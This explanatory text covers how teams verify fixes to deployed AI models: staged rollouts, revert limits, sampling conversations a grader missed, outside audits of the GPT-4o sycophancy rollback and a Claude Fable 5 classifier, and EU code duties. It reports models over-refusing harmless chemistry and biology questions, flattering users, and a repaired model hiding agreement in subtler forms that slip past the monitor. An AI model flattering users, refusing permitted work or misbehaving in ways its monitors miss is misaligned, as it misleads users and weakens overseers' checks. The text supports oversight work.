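The first stage can be a shadow run, in which the system sends a copy of each incoming message to the new version but shows the user only the old version's answer. The team then compares the two answers. A shadow run uses current traffic and real files, which a replay of saved conversations often lacks. But it can't show how users react to the new version. If the model is an agent, the team also has to block the new version's actions, or the customer may get the same email twice.

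Next, the team gives the new version to a small share of users, perhaps 1%. It should assign whole accounts rather than single conversations, because people change their habits over several sessions. It should also compare these users with people using the old version in the same week, because a rise in refusals of chemistry questions in May, for example, may be due to exam season rather than the new version.

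Each objective needs its own limit that triggers a return to the old version. For a repair to over-refusal, the team might revert if confirmed harmful answers exceed a set number, or if refusals of harmless questions haven't fallen by at least half. The team has to set these limits before the release, for the same reason it sets the margins of a re-audit in advance.

Rare failures take longer to detect. As an invented example, suppose the old version gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations, and the team wants to notice if the rate doubles. In a million conversations, the team would expect 10 such answers from the old version. If it reverts to the old version when the new one gives 16 or more, it has about a 5% chance of withdrawing a new version that is no worse, and an 84% chance of catching one that is twice as bad.

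A version that gives dangerous answers twice as often produces about 10 extra per million conversations, whether the team collects those conversations in ten days or in an afternoon. Releasing in stages helps because fewer conversations use the new version while the team reads the answers and switches back. The table assumes 10 million conversations a day and two days for the reversal.

| Share of users | Time to collect a million conversations | Extra dangerous answers during the reversal |
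|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 days | 2 |
| 10% | 1 day | 20 |
| 100% | 2.4 hours | 200 |

OpenAI released its April 2025 GPT-4o update to all users within two days, whereas Anthropic has since promised to release riskier changes to Claude Code gradually.

After the full release, the team can keep a small group of users on the old version to help tell whether a problem comes from the remedy or from a change in what people ask. If the old version is dangerous, keeping users on it would be wrong, but the team can run it in shadow mode, where nobody sees its answers.

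### Signals that mislead

Thumbs-up ratings, complaints and return visits are the easiest signals to collect. They are poor evidence that a remedy worked when the fault is flattery, as OpenAI learned from the GPT-4o update.

An experiment by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues suggests that this wasn't limited to one update. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that, in a study of 2,405 participants, a single sycophantic exchange made people up to 28% less willing to apologise or try to resolve a conflict, yet they still preferred the sycophantic models. A successful repair could therefore lower a product's ratings, and a team that reverts changes when ratings fall would undo it.

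The researchers needed a standard other than the user's approval, so they compared the models' judgments with other people's. One test used 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Eleven models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases on average. A team could test live conversations in a similar way by asking people who don't know the user to judge the advice, without telling them which version of the model wrote it.

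Complaints are more useful for detecting over-refusal, but they can also fall because dissatisfied users have left. If biologists give up on a product, its refusal rate drops and the remaining users are happier. The team should therefore follow everyone who was in the group at the start, including those who left. Rewording is a better sign of over-refusal than complaints, because a user who asks the same harmless question three times probably didn't get an answer.

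Averages can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic, as quoted by Willison, found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. If relationships make up 10% of such conversations and the rate for all the others is 7%, the overall rate is 8.8%. If relationships grow to 20% of the conversations, the overall rate rises to 10.6%, even though the rate for each topic is unchanged. Comparing the versions topic by topic avoids this problem.

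### Failures that the monitor missed

Most live monitoring relies on an automatic grader that flags suspicious conversations for people to read. This counts only the failures the grader can recognise. To estimate the rest, people also have to read a random sample of conversations that the grader did not flag.

Suppose that a grader flags 2,000 of a million conversations, and that readers confirm 1,200 as real failures. They then read 2,000 of the 998,000 unflagged conversations and find 4 more. (The figures are invented.) The estimated number of missed failures is

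998,000 × 4 / 2,000 ≈ 2,000

The true total is then about 3,200, and the grader catches roughly 38% of it. Because the estimate of missed failures rests on only four cases, its 95% interval runs from about 540 to 5,100, and the detection rate could be anywhere from 19% to 69%. Even this rough estimate is useful, since a team that looked only at flagged conversations would have reported 1,200 failures without knowing how many it had missed.

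The sample matters most if a remedy has made the fault subtler. For example, training might remove only blatant flattery, and the model might go on agreeing with users in less obvious ways. Confirmed flags might then fall from 1,200 to 300 while missed failures rise from 2,000 to 2,900. The monitoring chart would show a 75% improvement, but the total number of failures would not have changed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) reports that experts warned of this after the GPT-4o episode, which they saw as an unusually obvious case.

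Rare topics need their own samples. If spirituality makes up 2% of guidance conversations, a random sample of 500 contains only about ten, too few to notice a change from a 38% failure rate. The team can instead read 200 conversations on each important topic and weight the results by each topic's share of traffic.

### Independent checks of Fable 5 and GPT-4o

A company that checks its own remedy chooses the test, the grader and what to publish. Outside checks can correct for this, but there is little public record of them.

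After Anthropic built the new classifier for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the earlier safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic reports that the researchers consider the safeguards "extraordinarily strong", but its announcement gives no methods or figures. The verdict covers both versions, so it doesn't show that the new classifier was an improvement. It also doesn't address the extra mistaken blocks during ordinary coding. Comparing the two versions would require running the same attacks and the same harmless coding tasks against both, and reporting counts for each.

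Anthropic has promised to share new safeguards with the government for independent testing when it responds to a significant jailbreak. It also invited security researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. That should reveal attacks the safeguards miss, but probably not many false positives.

The evidence for GPT-4o after its rollback is weaker still. A reporter for CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It replied that, taken literally, "no evidence supports that any human is an actual deity". This was a single question, very close to the most notorious failure, so the answer does little to show whether the model would still praise a bad business plan.

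On 8 May 2025, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler asked whether ChatGPT was "actually fixed" and what tests for sycophancy would have shown if OpenAI had run them. According to Georgetown Law, by the end of July OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged any independent verification.

Later outside tests mostly examine GPT-4o's successors. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that researchers from City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. OpenAI also reports that newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for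 an earlier model.

These results support the decision to replace GPT-4o, but they can't show how well the rollback worked. The article also doesn't mention any test of whether the newer models contradict users who are right, the over-correction that Beigi and colleagues measured.

Anyone with an account can run a simple check for sycophancy. For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist told ChatGPT in one new chat that social media had made people happier and in another that it had made them lonelier. The replies began "I agree with part of that" and "Broadly, yes". One attempt at each proves very little, and ChatGPT may have agreed more with the second opinion because the evidence favours it. The same design would make a decent outside audit if it covered many topics, repeated each attempt and included a neutral version of each question.

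Short exchanges will miss faults that build up over time. In 2025, Anthropic tested OpenAI's public models in simulated high-stakes situations, often with long interactions, because these can bring out behaviour that ordinary testing with users is less likely to catch.

### A re-audit of facial analysis systems

The best historical example of an outside re-audit involves commercial systems that classify a person's gender from a photograph, rather than language models. The Gender Shades study tested these systems in May 2017 on a set of faces balanced by gender and skin type. The systems from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ all made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the companies the results in December 2017 and published them in February 2018, naming the companies.

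*Actionable Auditing* (2019) repeated the first audit's test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The three companies in the first audit had all released new versions within seven months of it. Their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 points.

| Company | Gap between best and worst group, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
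|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 points |

After the companies' repair, error rates for lighter-skinned men also fell, by up to 0.3 points. The repair therefore seems to have improved the systems' ability to tell classes apart rather than merely moving the errors to another group.

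The comparison with Amazon and Kairos supports the view that being named in an audit caused the improvement, but nobody had measured those two in 2017, so they may have been improving as well. The audited companies could also have fitted their systems to the test. That was harder because the researchers hadn't given the photographs to anyone before the second round, but the first paper contained enough information to rebuild the set.

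IBM's result is a good reason to have outsiders measure the error rate. IBM's own version of the test found an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the re-audit found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its system was at least 99% confident.

Success on this task didn't carry over to matching faces. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested 189 algorithms, mostly on whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones.

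### What to disclose

According to Georgetown Law's brief, OpenAI had not explained after the rollback which measures it used, what score an update needed for release, what exactly it changed, or how it verified that the correction worked. Also according to the brief, OpenAI had not explained how it told people that they had received answers that validated their doubts or urged them to act on impulse.

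A short notice can answer most of these. For the invented chemistry repair, it might read: "On 4 May we retrained the model to answer harmless chemistry questions. In a test of 2,000 such questions, refusals fell from 12% to 4%. Refusals of harmful questions stayed at 90%. The new version is slightly worse at flagging uncertain answers. We will review the change on 1 September." Users can then watch for the known regression, and outsiders can check the figures.

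Some details are better shared privately. A published list of the attacks that a classifier misses would help attackers, and a published test set soon stops being held out. A developer can give both to a government institute or another independent tester and publish only the totals.

### Duties under the EU code of practice

Developers of general-purpose models can follow the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they comply with its AI Act. The code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers only systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons. Many trade-off failures, including most needless refusals, fall outside the chapter, but a remedy that loosens a weapons classifier would be relevant to it.

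Companies that sign the code agree to keep assessing a model after its release. They run lighter tests at trigger points they define, such as after a certain time or when more users get access. They also monitor the released model, and if the results are concerning, they widen the assessment or repeat it in full. In any case, they carry out a full assessment before the model goes on the market, and again under the conditions in Measure 7.6 of the code.

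Each company also keeps a written framework describing how it manages these risks, which it must review every 12 months. It must review the framework sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate. One of the code's examples is a safeguard that has become, or is likely to become, materially less effective. A company that raises a biology classifier's threshold to reduce false positives should therefore measure how many more harmful requests get through. If the company updates the framework, it must include a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed, and send the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. This record covers the company's procedures, so users may still learn nothing about a particular change to a model.

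The code's introduction encourages methods that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". Fable 5's classifiers involve this trade-off, but the passage states a principle and sets no limit on false positives.

Assessments increasingly consider how a model is used after release. According to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office told signatories at a meeting on 17 July 2026 that the required monitoring can include analysis of how people actually use a model. It is less clear how much a repair can change a model before the result counts as a new model with its own obligations. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, has proposed ways to measure behavioural change that could help decide this.

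The code is voluntary but rests on a binding law. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### Closing the finding

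A team is under pressure to close a finding as soon as the complaints stop. It would be safer to require all of the following:

- The failure rate in live use, including the estimate from unflagged conversations, is below the limit set before release.
- Losses on the other objectives are within their margins, both overall and for the group most affected.
- Somebody who didn't build the remedy has confirmed the result with new prompts.
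- The failing prompts and their near neighbours are now part of the tests for every later release.
- The developer has published the change and its known regressions, and has set a date for the next review.

The GPT-4o finding would have failed the first condition after the rollback, because OpenAI published no sycophancy rate for the restored version.

The person who closes the finding shouldn't be the one who repaired the model. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In a company organised this way, the risk owner could propose closing a finding, and the people responsible for assurance could check the evidence and reject the proposal. A closed finding should be reopened if there is a new model, a changed system prompt or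 a cluster of similar complaints.

Removing a stopgap needs a test of its own. While the stopgap is in place, the team can't tell from live results whether the lasting repair works. Suppose that a line in the system prompt cut a model's failure rate from 10% to 4%, and that the team then retrained the model. Here are two possible results, again with invented figures:

| | With the stopgap | Without it |
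|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4% | 10% |
| Retrained model, good repair | 1% | 1% |
| Retrained model, poor repair | 1% | 8% |

Users see a failure rate of 1% either way, so the team has to test without the line to learn whether it can be deleted. The team should also check whether the line harms other objectives. If it does, as Claude Code's length limits did, it should be removed quickly. Otherwise its removal can wait. The team can then remove the line in stages, with the same limits for reverting as for any other change, and keep the old text ready to restore.

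The team needs more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. OpenAI could delete the goblin line from Codex after an afternoon's testing, because the worst outcome is that Codex mentions goblins a little more often.
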